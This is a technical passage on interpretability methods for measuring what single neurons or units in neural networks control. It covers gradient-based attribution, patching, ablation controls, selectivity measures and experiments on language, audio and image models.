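Integrated gradients is the standard method of this kind. Researchers first used it to divide a network's output among its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. The path runs from an uninformative baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input x. Each pixel's score is its change from x′ to x multiplied by its average gradient along the path. The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for x and x′.

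Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden units. A unit's conductance is the part of the total change that passes through it as the input moves along the path:

conductance of unit y = ∫ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα from α = 0 to α = 1

Here F is the network's output, and α is the position on the path, with 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the change in the output. A gain experiment scales one unit while the input stays fixed, whereas conductance is computed by changing the input, so all the units can change. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same unit.

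Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with real ablations in an image classifier that has 5,484 convolutional filters. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, removed them one at a time, and correlated the drop in the top answer's score with conductance. They then repeated the process for three other measures, using the ten filters that scored highest on each:

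| Measure | Correlation with the effect of ablation |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Average gradient along the path | 0.49 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 |

Gradient times activation, which is the gain derivative, predicted the effects of ablation best. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result because removing filters one at a time resembles measuring a slope. Their objection is fair if the aim is to divide up credit for the answer, but not if it is to predict what ablation will do. Conductance did find filters that mattered together, since removing an average of 3.7 of the highest-scoring ones was enough to change the classifier's answer.

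### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai and colleagues applied integrated gradients to single MLP neurons in BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. They raised one neuron's gain from zero to one, which raised its activation from zero to its normal value, and added up the gradient of the correct answer's probability along the way. They repeated this for several phrasings of the same fact, such as a country's capital, and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. Setting these "knowledge neurons" to zero generally lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activations generally raised it.

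Niu and colleagues disputed the name "knowledge neuron" in a 2024 paper, *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They found that the same procedure also picks out neurons for grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the following noun. Changing the neurons often shifted the probabilities without changing the model's answer. They argue that such neurons hold patterns in how words go together, which need not amount to factual knowledge.

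Their caution is mathematically justified. Integrating over a neuron's gain gives the effect of ablating it, so a high score means that the answer becomes less probable without the neuron. Removing a neuron that stores the fact would have this effect, but so would removing one that promotes city names in general or helps later layers process the question.

### Errors in language models

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching misses in language models with up to 12 billion parameters. One of the two main causes of these misses they identified is saturation, where an activation function or an attention pattern is flat at the clean value but not at the patched one, much like the flat part of the curve for a1.

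The estimate can also be wrong when a unit's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is ten times too small. To reduce this risk, Kramár and colleagues run one backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient at that layer, then average the sizes of the resulting estimates. They found this less useful over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on the next, so they recommend the plain estimate for neurons when using many prompts.

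Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. For the five components with the largest real effects, they divided the average error of the estimates by the range of the real effects. The result for attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B was about 20% on two tasks and 53% on recalling facts.

They traced most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost unrelated to the curvature of the output with respect to that neuron, with a correlation of 0.04. They therefore add a second-derivative term, which for the effect of an ablation gives

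estimated effect = D − ½ × d²m/dg² at g = 1

In small models, this reduced the error for MLP neurons by 56% to 67% when the patch changed the input to the activation function, but by only 2% to 7% when it changed the output. Zhang and Wang attribute the smaller reduction to the network's nearly linear response to changes made after the activation function. That is encouraging for gain experiments, which also change the activation function's output.

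For single units, the correction takes more computation than patching. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per component for the correction, while patching the component takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. The correction also wouldn't help with a1 in the example network, because both the slope and the second derivative are zero at g = 1. Their method of dividing the path into several steps would account for the bend, but it would take more computation.

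### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, improve the estimate by changing the backward pass. Their method, relevance patching or RelP, leaves the forward pass alone but treats certain quantities as constants when it computes gradients:

- the denominators in layer normalisation
- the attention patterns
- the factor by which a smooth activation function multiplies its input.

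The last of these shows why the method can predict ablations better than an ordinary gradient does. SiLU multiplies z by a factor that depends on z. At z = 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76, but the slope of the curve is 1.09. An ordinary gradient would predict that removing the input lowers the output by 2 × 1.09 = 2.18, which is more than the whole output. Holding the factor constant gives the correct prediction, 2 × 0.88 = 1.76.

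Gated units need one more rule. If a unit's activation is the product of 1.76 and 3, which is 5.28, multiplying each factor by its gradient credits the full 5.28 to both. RelP halves the gradient through the multiplication, so each factor gets 2.64 and the two credits add up to 5.28.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which two people's names change places. For the outputs of whole MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. But RelP also gives a1 an estimate of zero, because its constant factor for a ReLU unit that is on is 1, the same as the ordinary slope.

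### Small sets of neurons in Llama

Arora and colleagues used RelP to look for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. A circuit is a small part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. They estimated the effect of every MLP neuron at every token, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types. They then tested the neurons with the highest estimates on 40 new pairs.

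The test used real interventions on the original model. As in their comparison of activations with output entries, Arora and colleagues held every neuron outside the chosen set at its mean activation. They scored the set by how much of the margin survived:

faithfulness = (m(set) − m(none)) ÷ (m(all) − m(none))

Here m(set) is the average margin when only the chosen neurons keep their own activations, m(none) is the margin when all the neurons are at their means, and m(all) is the margin in the intact model. If these are 3.8, 0.5 and 4, the faithfulness is 3.3 ÷ 3.5, or 94%. The researchers also held the chosen neurons at their means and left the others alone. The same formula then gives what they call completeness, which should be close to zero if the set leaves out little that matters.

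With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, although it used ten backward passes and RelP used only one. The sets of neurons found with RelP were about as small as sets of learned features.

Earlier results were sharply different. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 learned features accounted for most of the model's performance on the same kind of task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons counted entries of the MLP block's output as neurons, instead of the activations inside the block.

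The result is limited because subject–verb agreement is a simple task with two possible answers, and because mean ablation can't detect neurons whose signal is the same on every sentence, such as unit c in the example network. RelP's advantage also depends on what researchers apply it to. On the MIB benchmark, which looks for circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP and attribution patching had the same average score of 0.08 (0 is best) for Llama 3.1.

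Arora and colleagues used RelP in the same way to find candidates for their state-capital experiments, including L23/N8079, the neuron whose gain they later swept.

### Learning the gains

Another approach is to let an optimiser choose many gains together. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, give a model a prompt with two competing answers. One begins "The capital of Germany is Paris" and then asks for the capital of Germany, so the model has to choose between Berlin and Paris. At each chosen place in the network, they multiply the activation vector by

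gain = 1 + β × α

The optimiser learns a separate α for each place, while β is a single setting for the whole network. If α is 0.3, the gain is 1.3 when β = 1 and 0.7 when β = −1. The optimiser adjusts the values of α to satisfy three aims:

- Effectiveness: the correct answer's logit should exceed the wrong one's by a set amount at β = 1, and the wrong one's should exceed the correct one's by the same amount at β = −1.
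- Faithfulness: the model's probabilities for the next token should change as little as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. (Arora and colleagues use the same word for something else.)
- Minimality: the sum of the absolute values of α should be small, which pushes most of the gains towards 1.

Two weights set the importance of faithfulness and minimality relative to effectiveness.

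Stoehr and colleagues compared this with learning a vector to add at each place. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, one gain per token at each of the 48 layers requires 48 × 19 = 912 numbers. The vectors have 1,600 entries each, so they require 1,459,200. In GPT-2 Small, the gains achieved similar trade-offs between effectiveness and faithfulness to those of the vectors while changing the network in fewer places. The vectors were better at switching the answer on new prompts in one direct comparison, but five training runs on the same prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions.

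These gains apply to whole vectors, not to single units. Apart from any output bias, scaling an MLP block's output at one token is the same as giving every unit in the block the same gain at that token. The result can therefore identify a block and a token but not a unit within the block. An experimenter could learn a gain for each unit with the same three aims, but a large model would need hundreds of thousands of gains for every token.

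Learned gains also measure something different from the gain derivative, since the optimiser searches for a combination of changes that works. If either of two units could switch the answer on its own, the penalty on changes may lead the optimiser to adjust one and leave the other at a gain of 1. A learned gain of 1 is therefore weak evidence that a unit doesn't matter.

### Confirming the estimates

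Whatever the method, the safest procedure is to rank the units by the absolute size of their estimates and then test the highest-ranked ones with real interventions. Kramár and colleagues do this by going down the list and patching one component at a time. The sign doesn't affect the ranking because a unit that strongly opposes the answer is also important. When they average over prompts, they average the absolute values of the estimates, so a unit with opposite effects on different prompts still ranks highly.

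Real interventions on the top-ranked units reveal which estimates are too high, wasting only a few runs, but they miss any important unit ranked too low to be tested. To check for such units, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining units together. For each unit, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. If the units' effects roughly add up, this puts a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be, without a separate run for every unit. Ablating a few units with large activations and near-zero estimates is also worthwhile, since a unit like a1 would be among them.

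The real measurements can also improve the remaining estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a few components account for most of the error, and that each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. If a unit's estimate is 0.2 and its measured effect is 0.5 on several prompts, it is reasonable to add 0.3 to its estimate on the next prompt. But the corrected value is still an estimate, and a claim about what a unit does should be based on its measured effect.

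## Checking that the effect is specific to the unit

A real intervention measures exactly how changing a unit affects the output on the prompts tested, but a large effect may not reveal much about the unit's role. Suppose ablating a unit lowers the margin of the right answer from 5 to 3. The unit may have supported that answer, but removing any signal of similar strength might have done the same, because later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training. Training makes right answers likely, so almost any disturbance tends to make them less likely. Controls are needed to distinguish this general damage from an effect specific to the unit.

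### Random units from the same layer

The easiest control is to repeat the experiment on randomly chosen units. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports this control for neurons associated with grammatical categories such as nouns and verbs. Disabling 5,228 of these neurons, 1.1% of the model's total, changed the category of the next predicted word 41.2% of the time. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it only about 3.6% of the time, so the effect depended on which neurons were disabled.

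The random units should come from the same layers as the unit being tested because some layers are much more fragile than others. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ablated groups of attention heads in three small language models. In one of them, OLMo 1B, ablating heads that seemed important for continuing sequences, such as the days of the week, cut accuracy by 81 percentage points. But ablating random heads in the same early part of the network cut it by 58 points on average.

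One random draw isn't enough for a reliable control. On another task, ablating five selected heads in OLMo lowered accuracy by 32 points, while ablating random heads in Xu's first control raised it by 5. Over ten draws, ablating random heads lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. For a single unit, each extra draw takes only one run per prompt. If the chosen unit were no different from the others, the chance of it having a larger effect than all K random units would be 1 in K + 1, which is about 5% with 20 draws and 1% with 99.

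Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, studied audio-language models that judge whether a speaker is cognitively healthy or impaired from the person's description of a picture, given as speech, a transcript or both. For each answer, they silenced the 0.5% of MLP neurons whose firing rates most favoured recordings with that answer. They compared each group with 20 random groups that had the same number of neurons in each layer. Seven of the 24 selected groups shifted the model's answers significantly more than the random groups did. Silencing one group in Kimi-Audio changed 88% of the model's correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16% for random groups.

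When there are only two possible answers, the direction of the shift is weak evidence by itself, because any disturbance that changes the model's preference must shift it towards one of them.

The statistical test also has to compare groups of neurons with one another. If it instead compares the chosen group with the random average prompt by prompt, even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough prompts, because almost any two interventions differ by some consistent amount. When Zhao and colleagues applied such a test to the random groups themselves, 75% to 95% of them came out significant.

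### Units that are equally active

Many units are nearly inactive on most inputs, so changing the gain of a random unit may have no effect only because the unit had little signal to scale. A stricter control uses units from the same layer that fire about as often and as strongly as the unit being tested.

Zhao and colleagues drew 20 activity-matched sets for each of the eight groups with the largest effects, including the seven that had passed the random control. Five of the eight comparisons are below. The margin is in favour of the answer associated with the selected neurons, so a positive effect means that silencing them made that answer less likely.

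| Model and input | Answer favoured | Effect of selected neurons | Effect of matched sets (mean ± standard deviation) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o, speech | impaired | 2.51 | 0.27 ± 0.95 | yes |
| Qwen3-Omni, speech and transcript | healthy | 1.77 | −0.16 ± 0.76 | yes |
| Kimi-Audio, speech and annotated transcript | healthy | 1.60 | 0.05 ± 0.60 | yes |
| Kimi-Audio, speech | healthy | 0.79 | 0.15 ± 0.41 | no |
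| Qwen3-Omni, speech and transcript | impaired | 0.83 | −1.60 ± 0.83 | no |

To test each group, they divided its distance from the mean of the K control sets by the spread of those sets, s, with a small allowance for the limited number of draws:

t = (effect − mean of controls) ÷ (s × √(1 + 1/K))

For MiniCPM-o, this is (2.51 − 0.27) ÷ (0.95 × √1.05) = 2.3. An ordinary set would give a value at least this far from zero about 3% of the time. The same group had passed the random control by a much wider margin, because the effects of random groups varied less.

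Six of the eight groups passed. The Kimi-Audio group in the fourth row had already failed the random control. The Qwen3-Omni group in the last row passed the random control but failed the activity-matched one, because equally active neurons had a larger effect on average, in the opposite direction.

A unit that fails this control may still have a role, because equally active units may do similar work. Zhao and colleagues found that their matched sets also tended to fire differently for healthy and impaired speakers.

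A control has to match the target unit at the level where the intervention takes place. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) ablated learned features that align with brain recordings and paired each with a control that had a similar firing rate and mean activation. It calculated both measures from averages over short stretches of time but ablated the features at individual tokens, where the controls had less activation. The comparison therefore made the brain-aligned features look somewhat more important than a closer match would have.

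If the experimenter replaces an activation with something other than zero, the size of the change matters more than the size of the activation. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports a control for this. The researchers moved neurons associated with a target language to their average activations on other languages. They then moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations, which did only about 1% as much damage to the target language.

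Even this match is incomplete, since the same change in activation adds more to the residual stream if the unit has a longer output vector. Multiplying the change by the length of the output vector gives a fairer comparison.

### Other answers and other tasks

A unit that every task depends on could pass both of these controls, so the experimenter also has to measure outputs that should stay the same if the unit affects only the behaviour under study.

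Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, did this within a single run. They trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles one placement at a time. In its last MLP block, they looked for neurons that fire when a particular empty cell has only one possible digit left. For each neuron and cell, they took the neuron's mean activation when one digit was possible and subtracted its highest mean for any other number of possible digits. A cut-off of 3.0 left 91 neurons, one for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten.

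On 1,000 held-out boards with two such cells, they then mean-ablated the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The logit of the right digit in that cell fell by 11.4, and its probability by 0.59. In the other cell, the logit of the right digit rose by 0.66. General damage would probably have hurt both placements, since they were on the same board and the unmodified model gave them roughly equal probabilities.

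Each neuron is specific to a cell rather than a digit, since it raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount. Earlier layers have usually ranked the right digit first already. The margin between the two cells' right digits changes by 11.4 + 0.66, or about 12.1, but a margin between two digits in the same cell would barely change.

For other tasks, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* defines a specificity gap:

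gap = fall in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average fall from ablating other tasks' circuits

For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the gap was only 0.7 percentage points, even though ablating these circuits generally did more harm than ablating random sets of the same size and composition. Different tasks' circuits were largely made up of the same MLP blocks. For circuits made of individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 points.

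Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected neurons on one task and ablated them on others. They used 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they estimated every MLP neuron's effect with attribution patching and took the top 0.1%, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then ran the other tasks with these neurons patched from a prompt that had a different right answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when both tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't:

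| Domain of the task used to select neurons | Fall on other tasks in that domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference was statistically significant in every domain except social reasoning. Comparing ablations across domains is a stricter control than ablating random neurons, because every group consists of neurons that appear to matter for some task.

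Three features of the design limit what we can conclude from the 25.9-point figure. Some tasks in the same domain are close relatives, such as addition in digits and addition in words. Patching also inserts misleading information, and in one model, switching to mean ablation reduced the fall within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 8.0, though the fall in other domains also shrank, from 2.7 to 0.6. Finally, specificity depended on the number of neurons. In the same model, the fall within domains was 12.9 times the fall across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 2.6 times for the top 5%. These results are for groups of neurons, so any single neuron in a group might be less specific or not specific at all.

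Testing a second task can also change how a result should be described. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) masked neurons that they had identified as specific to English in a Llama 2 model. The score on an English test fell from 0.458 to 0.348, much further than when they masked random neurons. But the score on a Vietnamese test fell by a similar proportion, from 0.372 to 0.281. Both tests have four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. The model therefore lost about 53% of its above-chance performance in English and 75% in Vietnamese. It would be misleading to call these English neurons, although they do matter for English.

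An off-target task is informative only if its measure has room to change. Zhao and colleagues used the speaker's gender, which the models judged almost perfectly and with great confidence. Six of the seven groups left these judgements unchanged, but a group could have had a considerable effect without changing any answer. The researchers therefore relied on the margin, which for five of the seven groups stayed within the range seen with random groups.

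Overall loss on ordinary text covers many behaviours at once, but averaging can hide a serious effect if the unit rarely fires. If a unit fires on one token in 10,000 and ablating it raises the loss there by 2, the average rises by only 0.0002. The experimenter should therefore also report the loss on just the tokens where the unit fires, excluding those in the target behaviour.

### Held-out inputs and rephrasings

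An effect may appear only on the prompts used to find the unit. To rule this out, the experimenter has to set some inputs aside before choosing the unit and test the effect on those. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a study of attention heads that used one set of prompts to select the heads, another to calculate the replacement values and a third to measure the effect. Without a separate set for calculating the replacement values, those values could suit the test prompts unusually well or badly.

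Held-out prompts often have the same format as the originals, so an effect on all of them may still come from the format. Zhao and colleagues ran two tests for this on the four groups with especially large effects. They reworded the whole prompt in one test and replaced the option letters A and B with the numbers 1 and 2 in the other. All four groups passed the comparison with random groups in both tests, and three also passed on recordings from a separate collection. Throughout the study, they ran every item with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a fixed preference for one letter would cancel out.

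Rephrasing can't show that a unit carries information about the question, since Yavuz's twelve nearly constant neurons passed this check too.

### Allowing for the choice of the strongest unit

When an experimenter tests thousands of units, the lead of the unit with the largest measured effect is probably due in part to chance in which prompts were used. Suppose that 1,000 units have no effect on average, but that each unit's mean effect varies from one sample of prompts to another with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of the 1,000 means will typically be about 0.32, which would look convincing if the experimenter had tested only that unit.

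In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) measured this problem for correlations at attention heads, not for ablations. At each head of Mistral-7B, Robbani compared the model's representations of demographic groups with real differences in those groups' survey answers. With the group labels shuffled, the best of 1,024 heads could reach a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 by chance, depending on the type of group. For groups defined by age and political party, the best real correlation was 0.74. It fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 when Robbani chose the head using some of the data and scored it on the rest.

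A similar correction works for interventions:

1. Measure every unit's effect on every prompt.
2. Flip the sign of all the effects on a randomly chosen half or so of the prompts, using the same flips for every unit.
3. Average each unit's effects and record the largest average in absolute size.
4. Repeat many times, and check whether the real effect exceeds at least 95% of the recorded values.

Each repetition selects its own highest-scoring candidate, so the comparison accounts for having searched over many candidates. Robbani used this method to test interventions at all 32 layers. Prompts that share a template or a subject aren't independent evidence, so their signs should be flipped together. The correction rules out luck in the choice of prompts, but a unit whose ablation harms every prompt equally will pass it easily.

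Selection can also go wrong in ways that correcting for the number of units won't catch. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network is a useful check. Han and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-2, which can't do their reasoning tasks. Their method separated language from reasoning in GPT-2 but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

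### Necessary, sufficient or specific

These controls support different claims, and a unit can meet one without meeting the others:

| Claim | Experiment | Control that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The network needs the unit's signal for the behaviour | Ablate the unit or patch in a value from another input | The same change to random and activity-matched units |
| The unit's signal is enough to produce the behaviour | Clamp the unit, add to its activation or restore its clean value | A change of the same size in other units |
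| The unit affects only this behaviour | Ablate or amplify the unit and measure other outputs | Other answers, other tasks and overall loss |

All three claims need held-out inputs and a correction for selection. The last is the hardest to support, because it covers every behaviour that the experimenter didn't measure. Kniazev and Fijalkow showed that ablating a cell's neurons leaves another open cell almost unaffected, but they didn't test sufficiency by switching the neurons on for a cell with several possible digits.

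Zhao and colleagues tested whether their selected neurons were necessary for the models' decisions by ablating them, and whether they were sufficient by pushing them towards their average activations for one answer or the other. In Kimi-Audio and MiniCPM-o, stronger pushes moved the decisions further, as expected if the neurons' signal were enough to control the answer. But pushes of the same size on random neurons also moved the decisions, and after correction for the number of tests, none of the selected groups had a significantly larger effect. The researchers therefore based their claim of selective influence on the ablations alone.

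## Comparing what activates a unit with what it controls

The inputs that activate a unit could be a useful guide to what it controls, although they don't prove it, and finding them takes much less work than a properly controlled intervention. In 2018, two groups of researchers tested whether these inputs predict the effects of ablation in image classifiers. They reached apparently opposite conclusions, largely because they measured different kinds of accuracy.

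### Class selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure of selectivity from neuroscience. They calculated each unit's mean activation on every class of image, averaging over the whole map for a convolutional channel, and then computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean over all other classes. For a ReLU unit, selectivity is 0 if the unit is equally active on every class and 1 if it is active on only one. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2) ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.5.

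The index doesn't depend on the strength of the signal, so a unit that averages 0.06 on dogs and 0.02 elsewhere also scores 0.5. A unit with a low score can still carry a lot of information. In a ten-class network, a unit that averages 1 on five classes and 0 on the other five distinguishes the two halves perfectly but scores only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with mutual information, which includes information about several classes, and got similar results. The index works poorly for gated units because their activations can be negative and the denominator can be close to zero.

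### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks: a fully connected one that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional one that sorts the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and the 50-layer ResNet-50, which sorts ImageNet images into a thousand classes. They set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much the loss rose on test images.

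In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from ablating it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less harm. Highly selective units were no more important than others in ResNet-50 either.

Depth could explain part of the negative correlation. Selectivity rose with depth in both convolutional networks, while ablations did more harm in early layers. Pooling the layers would therefore produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, they found most of the negative correlation in the early layers and no relationship in the later ones.

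Morcos and Barrett (2018) summarised the result for a general audience in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, saying that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones. The original paper suggested that highly selective units might harm performance, and that studying networks by focusing on these units might be misleading. It cautioned that the experiments had tested selectivity for classes, not for simpler features.

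### Accuracy on individual classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied with a similar experiment but also recorded the accuracy on each class. They trained each of two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places activates on beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class makes up 1/365 of the test images, so these two drops account for (23 + 15) ÷ 365 = 0.10 points, about half of the overall drop.

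Ablating another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single ablation lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier result that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less. But removing them reduced accuracy more for the class that was most affected.

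The largest of 365 changes will look big partly by chance, but two further tests suggest that chance isn't the main explanation. Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer's axes at random and found that ablating the new directions damaged the worst-affected class less than ablating real units did. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which class each unit's ablation would damage most, based on the unit's selectivity for every class. They trained it on three copies of AlexNet and tested it on two others, where it predicted the right class for 38% of units, compared with 0.27% for guessing. A unit's preferred inputs are therefore a useful guide to what it controls, although the classifier was still wrong for most units.

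### How both results can hold

Suppose a classifier has 100 equally common classes and two units with the following properties:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation on its preferred class | 9 | 3 |
| Mean activation on the other classes | 1 | 2 |
| Selectivity | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fall in accuracy on the preferred class | 30 points | 1 point |
| Fall in accuracy on each other class | 0 points | 1 point |
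| Fall in overall accuracy | 0.3 points | 1 point |

Unit B matters more than three times as much as unit A when measured by overall accuracy, while unit A matters thirty times as much as unit B when measured by the worst-affected class. Overall accuracy is the better measure for shrinking the network with the least damage, but finding what each unit controls requires looking at each class separately.

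The way a network is trained also affects how selective its units are and how much damage ablating them does. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation made units less selective. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, ablating a single unit did less damage to the worst-affected class. Dropout switches off random units during training, and adding it to the last convolutional layer greatly reduced the damage from ablating units there.

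*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that ablating units in a trained network also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. The study tested this by penalising selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports a follow-up study in which networks with less selectivity were more robust to corrupted images. Neither finding contradicts Zhou and colleagues, since a network that could have worked without a bed unit may still rely on the one it has.

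### Selectivity combined with strength

The relationship may look weak partly because selectivity was considered without the strength of the signal. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted the units in each layer of four image classifiers into 16 equal groups, first by selectivity and then by average activation. Selectivity was defined here as the difference between a unit's mean activation on the target class and on other classes. They ablated one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

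Ablating the most selective and most active group of units generally did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, it lowered the right answer's rank by nearly 300 places for pictures of bookcases. Ablating other selective groups often did little harm. The pattern was weaker in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where ablating several other groups also did damage.

Hayne and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, or probe, on each group's activations to detect the target class. Probes worked well both on units that fired strongly for the class and on units that fired much less for it than for other classes. But ablating the second kind did not affect the network's recognition of the class. A probe can therefore detect a class from a unit's low activation even if the network does not use that activation to recognize the class.

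### Object detectors in a scene classifier

A unit may also respond to an object that appears in several classes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, matched units to objects with a method called network dissection. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 1%. A separate model marked the regions that contained each of 1,825 concepts, such as objects, parts and colours. They scored each pair by its overlap:

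overlap = area marked for both ÷ area marked for either

Each unit was labeled with the concept it overlapped most. A unit can match a concept well even when the overlap is low. One unit in the scene classifier VGG-16 overlapped with airplanes by only 9%, but a cut-off on its activation distinguished pictures of airplanes from pictures of other objects with 85.6% accuracy.

Bau and colleagues then ablated each of the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. They ranked the units by how much each ablation harmed the recognition of ski resorts in the training images, and tested groups of them on new images:

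| Units removed | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, all common in pictures of ski resorts. The researchers chose the units by their effects and only then looked at their labels, so the experiment does not show that every snow unit matters for ski resorts.

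The 20 units also affect accuracy on other scenes. Misclassifying every ski resort image could lower accuracy over all 365 scenes by at most 100 ÷ 365 = 0.27 points, but accuracy fell by 0.7 points. More than half of the fall must therefore have come from other scenes, as one would expect if the network uses units for snow and trees to recognize several classes.

### Switching objects off and on in an image generator

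In the same paper, Bau and colleagues chose units by which objects their activations matched, then tested the units' effects. They used a generator, a network that turns random numbers into a picture, trained on photographs of churches. A generator's units activate before the image is produced, so a "tree unit" is one whose activation coincides with trees that appear later in the output.

They zeroed the 20 units in one layer whose activations overlapped most with trees. Over 10,000 generated images, this removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. Buildings stayed in place, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. The overlap had predicted the units' effect, but zeroing them left nearly half of the tree pixels.

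The researchers also clamped the 20 units that best matched doors to high values at chosen positions. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there had been a window, in a size and style that suited the building. Doing the same on a tree or in the sky almost never produced a door. Whether activating these units is enough to produce a door therefore depends on what the rest of the network is generating at that position.

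In another generator, trained on kitchens, the activation of a single unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. But the generator often drew windows when that unit was inactive, so the unit could not have been necessary for every window.

### Number units in a recurrent language model

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) first measured the effects of ablating units and then examined what activated those units. They studied an LSTM, a recurrent network whose units have gates that control what they store, keep and output. The network had 1,300 hidden units and was trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text.

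They zeroed each unit in turn and tested whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Each artificial test had 600 sentences with the same structure. Two units stood out, one for plural subjects (unit 776) and one for singular subjects (unit 988). In this table, "little change" means a fall of less than 10%:

| Test | Intact network | Plural unit ablated | Singular unit ablated |
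|---|---|---|---|
| "the boy greets" | 100% | little change | little change |
| "the boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| "the boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| Mixed sentences from real text | 93.9% | 75.3% | little change |

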